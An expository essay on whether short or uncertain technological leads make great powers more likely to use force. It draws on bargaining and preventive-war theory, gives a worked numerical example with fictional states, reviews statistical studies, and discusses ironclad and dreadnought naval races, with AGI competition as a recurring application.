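# Whether a Short or Uncertain Technological Lead Makes Great Powers More or Less Likely to Use Force

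## What a technological lead is and why its length and certainty matter

A technological lead is an advantage in militarily useful technology that one state (the leading power) holds over a rival (the trailing power). The size of the lead is how much more the leading power can do in war than the trailing power can, and its duration is how long the trailing power needs to catch up. Ironclad warships, the atomic bomb and the ballistic missile each gave one great power a lead over another, or the appearance of one, and the United States now leads China in artificial intelligence (AI). The terms apply to a particular technology, so a state can trail in warships and still have the larger army.

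Scholars disagree about how a brief or uncertain lead affects the chance of war. Some hold that a state must use a lead quickly if it expects to lose it, because a war would go better for it now than in five years. Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, calls this logic "better now than later". The rival may reason the same way and strike before the lead grows. Others argue that a lead nobody can measure is a poor basis for starting a war. Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that the military advantages of very capable AI would be uncertain and easy to overstate, and that wars over its development should be unlikely if policymakers understand this. Chicago Policy Review's *When Does War Transpire?* (2017) describes a study by Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub, which found that states tend to stay out of wars whose outcome is uncertain.

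The two sides are partly talking about different things, since a lead can be short or uncertain without being both.

### Terms

Revisionist action is the use or threat of force to change borders, spheres of influence (regions where a great power expects other states to defer to it) or the rules of the international order. Threats count because they can bring about these changes without a war, as when a government gives up a province to avoid a war it would lose.

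A window of opportunity is a period in which a state is stronger relative to a rival than it expects to be later. In his MIT lecture notes *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera lists several ways a window can lead to war. The declining state may attack outright, or it may bargain more roughly because a war now would not be so bad for it. It may cut negotiations short to get a result before its strength declines. It may also refuse to settle at all, because its rival cannot commit now to not exploiting its greater strength later (the commitment problem). Van Evera adds that real windows are rare, though states often perceive them.

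A state starts a preventive war when no enemy attack is imminent but it expects the balance of power to worsen and would rather fight sooner than later. It launches a preemptive attack when it believes an enemy attack is imminent and wants to strike first. *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, separates the two by these motives and uses Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967 as its model case of preemption. Israel's 1981 raid on the Iraqi nuclear reactor at Osirak is a classic case of prevention. International law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually does not accept preventive ones. Technological leads open and close over years, so they bear mostly on preventive war.

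Conversion means turning a technical advantage into fielded forces and then into political results. Diffusion is the spread of a technology to rivals by copying, theft, purchase or independent invention. A state has a secure second strike if its nuclear forces can survive an attack and retaliate with devastating effect.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. Most definitions in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) also require some autonomy. Karl Mueller's chapter includes the capacity for self-improvement in its definition, which is why enthusiasts expect explosive economic growth and transformed armed forces soon after AGI arrives.

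### Short leads and uncertain leads

Two imaginary states, Norland and Sudland, dispute a chain of islands. Sudland holds the islands, and its submarines keep Norland's fleet away. Norland's engineers then build a seabed sensor that can find those submarines.

Suppose a reliable spy tells Norland that Sudland will have quieter submarines in exactly three years. Norland's lead is short, and its length is certain. Now suppose that Norland has no spy and its analysts' estimates range from two years to twenty. The lead is uncertain and may well be long. The argument for acting quickly is strongest when Norland knows its lead is short, whereas the argument for caution depends on Norland not knowing how long its lead will last.

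A short lead also gives Norland a reason to hurry, but it gives Sudland a reason to wait, because the danger will pass. Levy likewise hypothesizes that a state is more likely to launch a preventive attack over a shift in power that it expects to be permanent than over one it expects to be temporary. His example is Britain in the mid-1930s, where the belief that Germany's advantage would not last was critical to the policy of appeasement.

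The effects of uncertainty are harder to determine. Levy points out that waiting is also a gamble, which weakens the argument that a government in doubt will be cautious and leave things as they are. A declining state does not know how far it will decline, what its rival will demand once stronger, or whether allies will help. Levy also cites psychological evidence that people facing losses accept larger risks, and that political leaders run excessive risks to keep what they have. Leaders who cannot tell how large a rival's eventual advantage will be may judge by how fast the rival is gaining, and expect one that gains quickly to end up far ahead. In all these cases, doubt about the future can make force more attractive. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, disagreed and compared going to war for such reasons to suicide for fear of death.

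Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that secrecy can lead to preventive war. When a state can see a rival's military investments, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from making them and peace holds. When the rival can hide the investments, the state may attack without conclusive evidence that they exist. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, a plain-language account of their argument, gives the example of Iran, whose government insisted that its nuclear programme was peaceful but would have said the same if it had been military.

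AI is easier to hide than missiles because progress in it lies in datasets, private code and computing clusters, as Sarah Kreps notes in her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. She concludes that uncertainty, rather than capability, drives miscalculation. She supports this with the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. That record is ambiguous, though. Uncertainty may have helped cause the crises, but none of them ended in open war between the two countries, and uncertainty may have contributed to that too.

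Leaders can feel sure of a lead that is hard to measure, and the difficulty of measuring it restrains only governments that recognise it. Robert Schub argues in *Are You Certain?* that certainty favours peace when the available information justifies it, but that leaders and advisers often treat their information as more precise than it is, which can make war more likely. He expects this error most often when a government excludes its senior diplomats from making the estimates, and when its leaders have no combat experience. New technology probably makes the problem worse. According to Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, rapid military change confuses policymakers' estimates of relative power and feeds false optimism.

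### Doubts about size, duration and conversion

A government may be unsure how large a technological lead is, how long it will last, or whether anyone can turn it into victory. It can have one of these doubts without the others, and they do not all have the same effect.

Norland doesn't know whether its sensor finds nine submarines in ten or only half of them, so it is unsure how large its lead is. Trials against its own boats in its own waters will only partly settle this. How much the answer matters depends on how hard it is to attack. Van Evera illustrates this with a ratio of forces between two states that shifts from 2:1 to 1:2. If an attacker needs a 3:1 advantage to conquer, the shift matters little, because neither state could conquer the other before or after it. If an attacker needs only 1.5:1, the first state could conquer its rival before the shift, and the rival could conquer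 it afterward. A mistake about the size of a lead is therefore most dangerous when its true size is close to the advantage an attacker needs.

James Fearon has argued that governments should be more careful when conquest is easy, since they would then lose everything if they lost a war. Van Evera accepts this logic but finds very few policymakers in history who reasoned that way. His finding should lower confidence in any theory that infers caution from danger alone.

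A lead's window opens only once the leader has deployed the technology, so a short enough lead may offer no window at all. Norland has a working sensor today, but its navy needs two years to lay the network and train the crews. If Sudland needs three years to build quieter submarines, Norland's window lasts one year. If the estimates for Sudland range from two to twenty years, the window could last from zero to eighteen years. Fearon expects similar delays with AGI, because turning an idea into something usable in the field takes engineering, production and training. Mueller assumes that states would need more than a few years to integrate AGI widely into their armed forces and economies.

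Analysts also disagree about whether diffusion would end a lead in AI. A commentary in Lawfare argues that racing ahead often speeds up competitors, because they rapidly copy AI knowledge, reverse-engineer it and distil it (train one model on the outputs of another). *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models two competing economies, one with an early lead in AGI, in thousands of simulations with different assumptions. In some, diffusion and the slowness of new investment eroded the lead. In others, wider use of the technology produced data and income that went back into improving it, and even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance. The size of an early lead is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, and Sytsma advises governments to watch the strength of this feedback as well as capability milestones. The results are possibilities rather than forecasts, since the model assumes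 that AGI can fully replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it reliably.

A state must also convert its technological lead into political gains. Once Norland can find Sudland's submarines, it must still sink them, land troops on the islands, hold the ground and get Sudland to accept the loss. States sometimes manage this with a technical edge, and Fearon credits early and skilful use of drones with helping Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. But the edge tends to wear down against a capable opponent. Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each side has countered the other's drones with jamming and netting. He also notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that the cause was not a lack of military capacity.

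A rival's secure second-strike capability is the hardest obstacle to conversion. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, yet Fearon judges that its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. America's thousands of additional warheads do not change that. If Sudland has such forces, Norland might still take a few remote islands, but it could not safely march on Sudland's capital, however good its sensors are.

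Of the three kinds of doubt, doubt about whether a lead can be converted into victory seems to restrain force most dependably. If neither side believes that the lead could win a war, the leading power gains little by using it and the trailing power has little to fear from it. If the doubt is only about the lead's size or duration, there is still an advantage to gain or fear, though its value or timing is unclear.

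### Three ways a lead can lead to force

Norland may exploit its lead by demanding the islands and invading if Sudland refuses. It may also attack to keep its lead, for instance by bombing the shipyard where Sudland is building the quieter submarines. Or Sudland may attack to stop the lead from growing, by cutting the sensor cables before the network covers the whole strait.

Recent work on AI covers all of these. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or deny them to rivals. Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, considers an attack to halt a rival's progress the most relevant path to conflict, but adds that a state that already had AGI might attack to preserve its advantage. He also argues that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more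 here than the actual rate of progress.

Exploiting a lead is revisionist action and requires a government that wants something it does not have. But a Norland entirely content with its borders might still bomb the shipyard out of fear of what Sudland would demand later. How long such a strike delays the adversary depends on the target. Levy notes that if the adversary can rebuild within a few years, the benefit may be too temporary to justify the risk.

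Sudland's position is different because it is behind. Weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, because they would probably lose, though Levy names Japan in 1941 as an important exception. But a state that trails in one technology may not be weaker overall, and cutting cables demands much less of Sudland than a war would, at least until Norland responds. How tempted Sudland is to act depends on how large and lasting it expects Norland's advantage to be. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) trace the danger of an all-out AGI race to the expectation that the winner will enjoy an "overwhelming and enduring" advantage. A trailing power that believes this has a much stronger motive to act early than one that expects to catch up in three years.

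In the example so far, the state with the new technology also wants the islands. Often, though, the leading power will be content with the existing order and the trailing power will want to change it, particularly if the trailing power's economy and armed forces are growing. Van Evera, following the political scientist Robert Gilpin, observes that rising states tend to think their new power entitles them to higher status and a wider sphere of influence. Which state gets a technology first therefore matters, as well as how far ahead it is. Fearon gives the hypothetical example of China obtaining AGI-enhanced targeting before the United States and using it to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

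Suppose instead that Norland holds the islands and Sudland wants them. Norland's sensors then protect the existing border. Sudland might seize the islands in the two years before the network is ready, or it might wait to attack until it has quieter submarines. The shorter Sudland expects Norland's lead to be, the more reason it has to wait.

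## When attacking before a lead fades pays: the model and its statistical tests

Norland and Sudland could in principle divide the islands roughly as a war would, and keep the ships and lives that the war would destroy. Suppose the islands are worth 10 in all, each side would lose 2 by fighting, and Norland has a 60% chance of winning. War is then worth 4 to Norland (6 minus 2) and 2 to Sudland (4 minus 2), so both do better under any deal that gives Norland between 4 and 8. In this bargaining model of war, explaining why states fight means explaining why they fail to find such a deal, which Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls the inefficiency puzzle.

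Two of the causes of war that Fearon identified in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) bear on technological leads. A government may know something about its own strength that it cannot credibly reveal, so its rival offers too little. Or both governments may know which deals would be better than war but be unable to trust each other to keep them, which is the commitment problem. Fearon also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided. Powell argues that these are commitment problems too, because the two sides could draw lots with the same odds as the war if the loser could be bound to accept the result.

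### The commitment problem

In Fearon's account of preventive war, one state is about to grow stronger and both sides know it. Each year the rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. Once power has shifted, the rising state will demand the most that the declining state would concede rather than fight. It may sincerely promise better terms today, but later it will have no reason to honour them, and the declining state will have no way to enforce them. The declining state therefore compares fighting now with accepting one year of good terms followed by many years of poor ones.

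In this model, both governments correctly judge who is stronger and by how much, and each knows that the other wants to avoid the losses of a war. Fearon argues that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept once it is weaker, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to take Saudi Arabia, it would not have invaded the United States, but it would have controlled enough oil to bargain with the United States from a strong position.

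Norland, the declining state, also cannot bind itself to fight next year rather than accept worse terms. If it could, Sudland would gain nothing in negotiations from its quieter submarines, and Norland would have no reason to attack now.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a preventive war by giving up part of what makes it stronger. Fearon interprets the old European custom of "compensation," in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too, as a way to weaken the rivals' motive for such a war. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) doubt that this would work for a technology with very large effects, because the rising state would have to make concessions before the shift in power, and they would be large enough to threaten its survival.

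### A worked example

Let the islands yield 1 a year, and let Norland value each year's yield at nine tenths of the previous year's, so that holding the islands for ever is worth 10 today. The winner of a war keeps them for good. War costs Norland C. Its chance of winning is p1 this year and p2 from next year, when the quieter submarines arrive. Norland attacks if

10 × p1 − C > 1 + 0.9 × (10 × p2 − C)

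The bracket counts as zero if it is negative, because Norland can always decline to fight.

The left side is what Norland gets by fighting now. The right side is the most that Sudland can credibly offer for peace, which is all of this year's yield and, from next year, just enough to make peace no worse for Norland than war. Sudland can promise more, but next year it will have no reason to keep that promise. This is Fearon's condition, rewritten from the declining state's side with a discount factor of 0.9.

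If C = 2, p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0.5, fighting now is worth 6 − 2 = 4 and waiting is worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, so Norland attacks. It attacks even though its chance of winning will fall by only ten percentage points and Sudland would hand over everything the islands produce this year. If p2 were above about 0.53, Norland would stay at peace.

| Norland's situation | Attack now | Wait | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
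| War costs 2; chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5 next year | 4 | 3.7 | Attacks |
| The same, but with an even chance that the lead lasts for good | 4 | 4.15 | Holds back |
| The lead is sure to last | 4 | 4.6 | Holds back |
| The chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.5 over ten years, by 0.01 a year | 4 | 4.51 | Holds back |
| War costs 7.5; chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.5 next year | 0.5 | 1 | Holds back |

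The speed of a loss matters as much as its size. When the same ten-point loss is spread over ten years, Norland never has a reason to attack, because each year Sudland can make up for the small loss to come. In Powell's general version, bargaining breaks down when power shifts within a single period by more than the two sides save by not fighting. He finds the same mechanism behind preemptive attacks. When striking first brings a great advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives that advantage to its rival, which amounts to a sudden loss of power.

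Up to a point, raising the cost of war deters Norland less than one might expect. If C rises from 2 to 4 in the first row, Norland still attacks, because attacking is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1.9. A higher cost also weakens Norland's threat of war in next year's bargaining, so it lowers the value of waiting as well as of attacking. The motive to attack disappears only when C reaches 5. In the last row, Norland would win four wars out of five and is about to lose much of its edge, but a war would leave it with less than one year of peaceful revenue. Nuclear retaliation deters in this way, since it need not change who would win if it makes victory cost nearly as much as the prize is worth, or far more.

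Powell also describes how war can start without a shift in power. If a state must pay for large forces every year to deter a rival, it may prefer a single war that removes the threat. A long technological race could make a leading power more willing to go to war for the same reason, even if it expected to stay ahead.

### Doubt about how long the lead will last

The first three rows of the table differ only in what Norland believes about how long its lead will last. Norland attacks when it is sure of losing the lead, but an even chance that the lead will last is enough to keep the peace. Peace is still less attractive at even odds than it would be if the lead were certain to last. Whether doubt about duration restrains leaders therefore depends on what they would have believed otherwise. With these numbers, Norland attacks only if it thinks the lead has less than a one-in-three chance of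 lasting.

A state's incentive to attack during a short lead changes over time. In the earlier example, a reliable spy tells Norland that the quieter submarines will arrive in exactly three years. Norland has no reason to attack at once, since it can take what Sudland will concede for peace this year and be just as strong next year. In the model, it attacks only in the last year before the submarines arrive. Without a spy, Norland cannot time its attack as precisely. It runs some risk of losing its lead every year, and it attacks once it puts the risk for the coming year above two in three. It may therefore lose its lead before it attacks.

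Bas and Coe model a state that has a new weapon and a rival that might acquire it in any given period. They find that war is more likely when the expected shift in power is large, probable and lasting. The shift must exceed the combined losses both sides would suffer in a war, or the state has no motive to attack. But even a huge shift does not lead to war if it is unlikely to come soon. As the rival's programme matures, its chance of success in each period rises, and so does the value of attacking. A government that is willing to attack near the end may therefore wait for years, then find that its rival has finished early. Bas and Coe suggest that this is part of what happened when the Soviet Union built its atomic bomb.

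This gives the rival a reason to hide its progress. If Norland could see every step in Sudland's shipyard, it would know when the submarines were about to sail and would have the strongest motive to strike then. If it could see nothing, it would have to spread its guesses over many years, and no single year would look urgent. Sudland cannot get the same result by announcing that work is going badly, because it would announce that whether or not it was true.

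Bas and Coe's clearest case of an attack under a lead that was bound to fade comes from New Zealand. In the early nineteenth century, European ships brought muskets to northern Maori tribes, who raided southern tribes that had none. The Musket Wars lasted almost 30 years and, by some estimates, reduced the Maori population by more than a quarter through deaths and other losses. The northern tribes expected the Europeans to trade elsewhere soon, so they had reason to attack quickly. The case fits the model, but it also fits a simpler explanation. Muskets made raids easier, and so did the potatoes that Europeans had introduced, which let war parties travel much further. The northern tribes might have attacked even if they had expected to keep their monopoly.

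A technology can also cause war before anyone has it, if both sides know what is coming and which of them it will favour. Bas and Coe apply this to the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, following historians who think Israel's nuclear programme did much to cause it. On this account, Israel struck first because it feared that Egypt would bomb the programme, so the standard example of a preemptive war began with fear of a preventive attack. Other historians dispute this. Bas and Coe expect little danger of war when states do not know what the next technology will be, because most new weapons change the balance of power only slightly.

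### Doubt about how large the lead is

Suppose now that Norland knows its lead will fade next year but has not measured how good its sensor is. Its chance of winning is either 0.7 or 0.5, with even odds. The average is 0.6, so a government that goes by averages still attacks, because attacking is worth 4 and staying at peace is worth 3.7. Uncertainty about the size of the lead restrains Norland only if its leaders give extra weight to the bad outcome. They don't have to be very timid, since they will stay at peace if the risk of having the poor sensor lowers the value of attacking by more than 0.3.

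Norland could also test the sensor first. If the lead will last, a year of trials does little harm and may save it from a disastrous war. But if the lead fades next year, the results will come too late for Norland to attack with an advantage. So when a lead is short and its size is unknown, the leading state must either attack without testing it or give up the chance.

The case is different when Norland knows how good its sensor is and Sudland does not. Suppose the lead is permanent, so that duration plays no role, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 2. Norland will accept no less than 5 if the sensor is good and no less than 3 if it is poor. Sudland can offer 5 and keep 5, or offer 3 and try to keep 7. If it offers 3 and the sensor is good, Norland fights and Sudland can expect only 1. Offering 3 is better for Sudland on average if it thinks there is less than a one-in-three chance that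 the sensor is good. Sudland's doubt, not Norland's caution, then causes a war whenever the sensor is good.

Norland can't clear this up just by saying that its sensor is good, because a government with a poor sensor would say the same. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might teach Sudland how to evade the sensor. Fearon finds the same difficulty in the war between Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused to make real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region and knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army, but it could not prove any of this to the Russians without revealing how it meant to fight. Fearon reports that almost all historians who have studied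 the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

Fearon adds that a rising state may seek a war to show that it is stronger than others realise. A lead that rivals underestimate can therefore be more dangerous than one they overestimate, at least if the state that holds it is dissatisfied with what it has.

More information does not always help prevent war, however. In the usual models of bargaining under uncertainty, a fully informed state would always rather buy its rival off than fight, however much the rival wanted. Powell objects that this is a strange account of the 1930s. Britain made concessions while it was unsure how much Hitler wanted and could still hope to satisfy him. As it became more confident of the answer, it lost that hope and became less willing to make concessions.

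### Doubt about what a rival is building

Debs and Monteiro argue that a state that cannot see whether its rival is arming may attack on suspicion. They point out that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments that states choose to make, not from economic growth. They also conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely it is that the state attacked was not arming, because an effective threat deters most states from starting a programme and those still under suspicion are more often innocent. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

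Debs and Monteiro's result is compatible with the earlier finding that hiding progress makes attack less attractive, because the two concern different kinds of secrecy. Debs and Monteiro study secrecy about whether a programme exists, which weakens deterrence and can bring on a war against a state that has none. In Bas and Coe's first model, everybody knows the programme exists but not how soon it will succeed, and secrecy about its progress mostly postpones an attack.

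Uncertainty about a rival's progress does not postpone an attack for ever. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, study a state that can invest in a nuclear programme while a rival gathers patchy intelligence about it. Suppose the programme must complete two stages, such as producing the material for a bomb and then building a device that works. If attacking a programme that has completed the first stage is worthwhile, the rival attacks when it learns that the stage is complete. It may also attack after hearing nothing for long enough, because the programme has probably advanced in the meantime. If the first stage is the easier of the two, silence eventually makes the rival almost certain that the programme has completed it. A lucky report that work is still at an early stage can end such a crisis without an attack. If no reports arrive, the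 rival may attack a programme that had stalled.

Bas and Coe find that policies meant to slow proliferation, by delaying programmes or monitoring them more closely, may encourage it. In related work on agreements to stop a nuclear programme, they conclude that a deal is possible only if a damaging conflict would occur without one. A deal is most likely early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success. A late deal has to be more generous, so a state that expects one will refuse an early deal and keep building.

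### The dispute over windows of opportunity

This shows that attacking before a lead fades can be rational, but not how often governments do it. In *Windows of Opportunity: Do States Jump Through Them?* (1984), Richard Ned Lebow doubted that a favourable military moment is usually enough to make leaders start a war. He was writing when many American strategists feared that new Soviet missiles had opened a "window of vulnerability".

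Van Evera, by contrast, argues in *Causes of War* that war is more likely when relative power fluctuates sharply. He finds preventive motives in most of the wars he surveys, from Sparta's fear of Athens to Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956, after Egypt bought a large quantity of Czech arms. One objection is that a closing window gives the declining state a reason to fight but gives the rising state an equal reason to keep the peace, so the two might cancel out. Van Evera replies that the commitment problem often stops the rising state from keeping the peace even if it wants to, and that the rising state tends to hide its grievances to avoid provoking an attack, which leaves them unresolved. He accepts that windows are less dangerous when a declining state can find new allies, build up its own forces, or has little to quarrel about with its rival, but he thinks such conditions are uncommon.

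Dale Copeland's *The Origins of Major War* (2000) argues more narrowly that the states that start major wars are usually dominant military powers that expect a deep decline they cannot reverse by other means. When there are several great powers, the declining state needs to be clearly stronger than each of the others, because it may have to fight more than one of them, but with only two, a state may attack even if it is no stronger than its rival. Copeland's evidence is a set of detailed case studies, including both world wars (he treats 1914 as a German preventive war), Cold War crises and several earlier conflicts. He emphasizes overall military power and its economic foundations, so losing a lead in one technology matters in his theory only if it is part of a wider decline.

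These positions are less opposed than they look. Van Evera and Copeland mostly start with wars and look for windows among their causes, while Lebow asks how many windows led to war. Most wars could follow a closing window even if most closing windows ended in peace.

### Why counting famous wars misleads

A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, held that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Even if he was right, that would not establish that closing windows make war more likely. Suppose that over a century great powers think they see 200 closing windows, and eight of these are followed by war. Suppose also that there are 50 comparable disputes in which nobody sees a window, and two of these lead to war. Four fifths of the wars then follow a perceived window, but the windows make no difference to the likelihood of war, which is 4 per cent in both groups.

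Van Evera does not make this comparison. He acknowledges that the obvious test is to check whether wars are more common in times and places with more and larger windows, but he omits it because collecting the data would take an enormous effort. Instead, he tests the steps in his explanation against three case studies. These can show that leaders reasoned as the theory predicts, but not how often leaders reasoned the same way and then did nothing. This omission is more serious because he believes that windows are often perceived but rarely real. If generals are always warning that time is running out, such warnings will precede wars even when they don't help cause them.

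Erik Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999), argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If he is right, a single famous case of war or peace is weak evidence about whether leads cause wars. Testing that would require many cases, with and without leads, and with and without war.

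### Statistical tests

Nuclear programmes are the best-studied group of cases. A weapon about to appear threatens a large and sudden shift in power, yet governments have usually passed up their many opportunities to attack a nuclear programme. The United States regards proliferation as a serious threat but has seldom responded by attacking nuclear facilities (Bélanger 2018). Still, Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* covers more than ten military strikes. Several of the programmes attacked were officially peaceful and under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. That fits Debs and Monteiro's argument that states attack without conclusive evidence, though it does not show whether the attackers' suspicions were right.

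In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined when states attacked nuclear programmes, or seriously considered it, between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do either when they had fought the country with the programme before, when the two had very different foreign policy interests, and when that country was highly autocratic. The size of the coming shift in power is therefore only part of the explanation, since the same bomb would alarm an enemy much more than a friend. Some of the attacks, such as the Allied raids on the heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, took place in wars that had started for other reasons. These cases show what states bomb during a war but are little help in explaining why states start one.

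Bas and Coe tested their 2016 model against the history of states with nuclear programmes and the rivals that might have attacked them. They report, contrary to earlier studies, that a programme's progress and the rival's intelligence estimates of that progress explain the character and outcome of most of these encounters. If so, a study that records only whether a programme existed will miss the main cause, because two states can be at peace for a decade and near war in the eleventh year. The result also supports the model's account, in which leaders wait until the last moment, and implies that a closing window alone is a poor predictor of war in any particular year.

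Research on arms races covers many more kinds of weapon, but its results are mixed. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) reviews this research. Early studies by Lewis Fry Richardson and Michael Wallace found that rapid arming and the outbreak of war tend to go together. Horn (1987) found that short bursts of rapid arming do not raise the risk. Sample (1997) found that most arms races go with a higher chance of conflict, but that races in nuclear weapons and races between bitter rivals do not. Van Evera suggests that hostility may cause both the arming and the wars, in which case the correlation would not show what effect weapons have. Most of these studies also concern races to accumulate weapons, in which neither side needs to have a technological lead.

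A direct test of whether short leads cause wars would have to measure what leaders expected, using the estimates they had at the time. In Bas and Coe's first model, a government may attack to prevent a shift in power that would never have come, and another may not attack shortly before a large shift because it thought it had years to spare. A researcher who looked only at how power actually changed would record the first case as a war with no shift behind it and the second as a large shift that caused no war, even though both governments could have been acting exactly as the theory predicts.

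## Ironclads and dreadnoughts: short naval leads that did not lead to war

France and Britain each held a lead in warship design, and neither used it to start a war. Ministers and admirals left detailed records of what they expected from these leads.

### Gloire and Warrior

For 200 years navies had compared their strength by counting wooden sailing battleships, and a forty-year-old ship could still fight in the front line. Steam engines and iron armour ended this in the 1850s. France ordered Gloire, a wooden warship covered in iron plate, in March 1858, launched her in November 1859 and had her in service by August 1860. Britain ordered the iron-hulled Warrior in May 1859 and completed her in October 1861.

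The gap between the two ships was therefore about fourteen months, but France kept its lead in numbers for longer. Going by the dates Lambert gives for each ship in *Politics, Technology and Policy-Making, 1859-1865*, France had six seagoing ironclads at the end of 1862 and Britain had four. Britain moved ahead only in February 1864.

The new ships mattered most because they could attack harbours. The guns in British coastal forts could not hurt an armoured ship, so a few ironclads might steam up to a naval dockyard such as Portsmouth and destroy it. Lambert argues that France designed Gloire for this purpose and that the emperor, Napoleon III, meant it as a threat. Napoleon wanted to redraw the map of Europe, adding much of Belgium, Savoy and the Rhineland to France, and he wanted Britain's support. In 1860 his ambassador in London warned that Britain would lose its dockyards if it did not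 back France over the union of the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. France therefore used its lead for revisionist action, though it never attacked.

Many people in Britain expected an invasion. *Fearing for Merseyside* (Crossland, 2019) dates the scare from the spring of 1858 to the winter of 1859, so it was over before Gloire entered service. It began with a quarrel over an attempt by revolutionaries, including British citizens, to assassinate Napoleon III. Lord Palmerston, prime minister from the summer of 1859, only half believed in the danger but encouraged the alarm because it helped him pay for defences. His government decided to spend £10–11 million on forts, mostly around the dockyards. Naval spending rose from £8.2 million in 1859 to £13.3 million in 1861, and the 1859 budget raised income tax from five pence in the pound to nine.

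The Duke of Somerset, the minister in charge of the navy, was in less of a hurry to build ships. In February 1861 he learned that France had ordered ten more ironclads. His admirals warned that France might command the Channel by spring 1862, and asked for ten new ships and ten conversions of old ones. Somerset preferred to wait for Warrior's trials and for a better way of attaching armour. That summer he decided to convert five unfinished wooden battleships and build three very large iron frigates. Britain completed the first conversion in May 1863, almost two years before any of the ten French ships entered service. Somerset was able to wait partly because France did not hide its programme, and Britain had obtained detailed drawings of the new ships.

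France had several reasons not to attack. A war would have ended Napoleon's hopes of British support, and the German powers would probably have taken advantage of it. The French public was ambitious but largely opposed to war. France had also built its ironclads cheaply, since they only had to look capable of fighting. By the middle of 1860 it was planning a new class of floating batteries to defend its harbours, which implied that it expected to lose control of the sea. In December 1861 Napoleon gave up the power to raise extra money without consulting parliament, and the building programme slowed.

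France gained little from the threat. British naval weakness limited what Palmerston could do about Italy in 1859, but Italy then united in a form that suited Britain better than the loose federation Napoleon III wanted.

### Dreadnought and the German fleet

In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, which carried ten 12-inch guns, while earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. It outclassed every other battleship, including Britain's own. Britain gained a lead in the new type but made its large stock of older ships less valuable, which gave Germany a chance to compete.

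Germany designed its first dreadnoughts partly independently of Britain's. Emperor Wilhelm II had approved a design armed mainly with heavy guns in March 1905, though his navy revised it several times. German yards began the first four ships between June and August 1907. Nassau entered service on 1 October 1909, Westfalen in November, and Rheinland and Posen in the spring of 1910. Britain therefore had dreadnoughts in service about three years before Germany did.

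The table counts the ships listed as completed in *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, including both dreadnought battleships and battlecruisers, which were faster and usually had thinner armour. It leaves out the German cruiser Blücher, which had smaller guns. Because the source mostly groups ships by class, the table lists some, including Rheinland and Posen, a year before they entered service.

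| Year | Britain, total completed | Germany, total completed | British margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1908 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1909 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 11 | 3 |
| 1912 | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| 1914 | 34 | 22 | 12 |

Germany had nearly four fifths as many of these ships as Britain in 1911, but only about two thirds as many in 1914. Britain's 1914 total includes two ships that it was building for Turkey and seized when war broke out. Britain's technical lead disappeared within three years, while its lead in numbers shrank and then grew again.

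Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, had wanted it to be two thirds the size of Britain's. He believed a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would therefore have to accept Germany as an equal world power. But Britain also had more ships on the way. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, counts 45 British ships in service or under construction at the start of the war and 26 German ones. He considers the race decided almost as soon as it began, because Germany, unlike Britain, could not raise the money.

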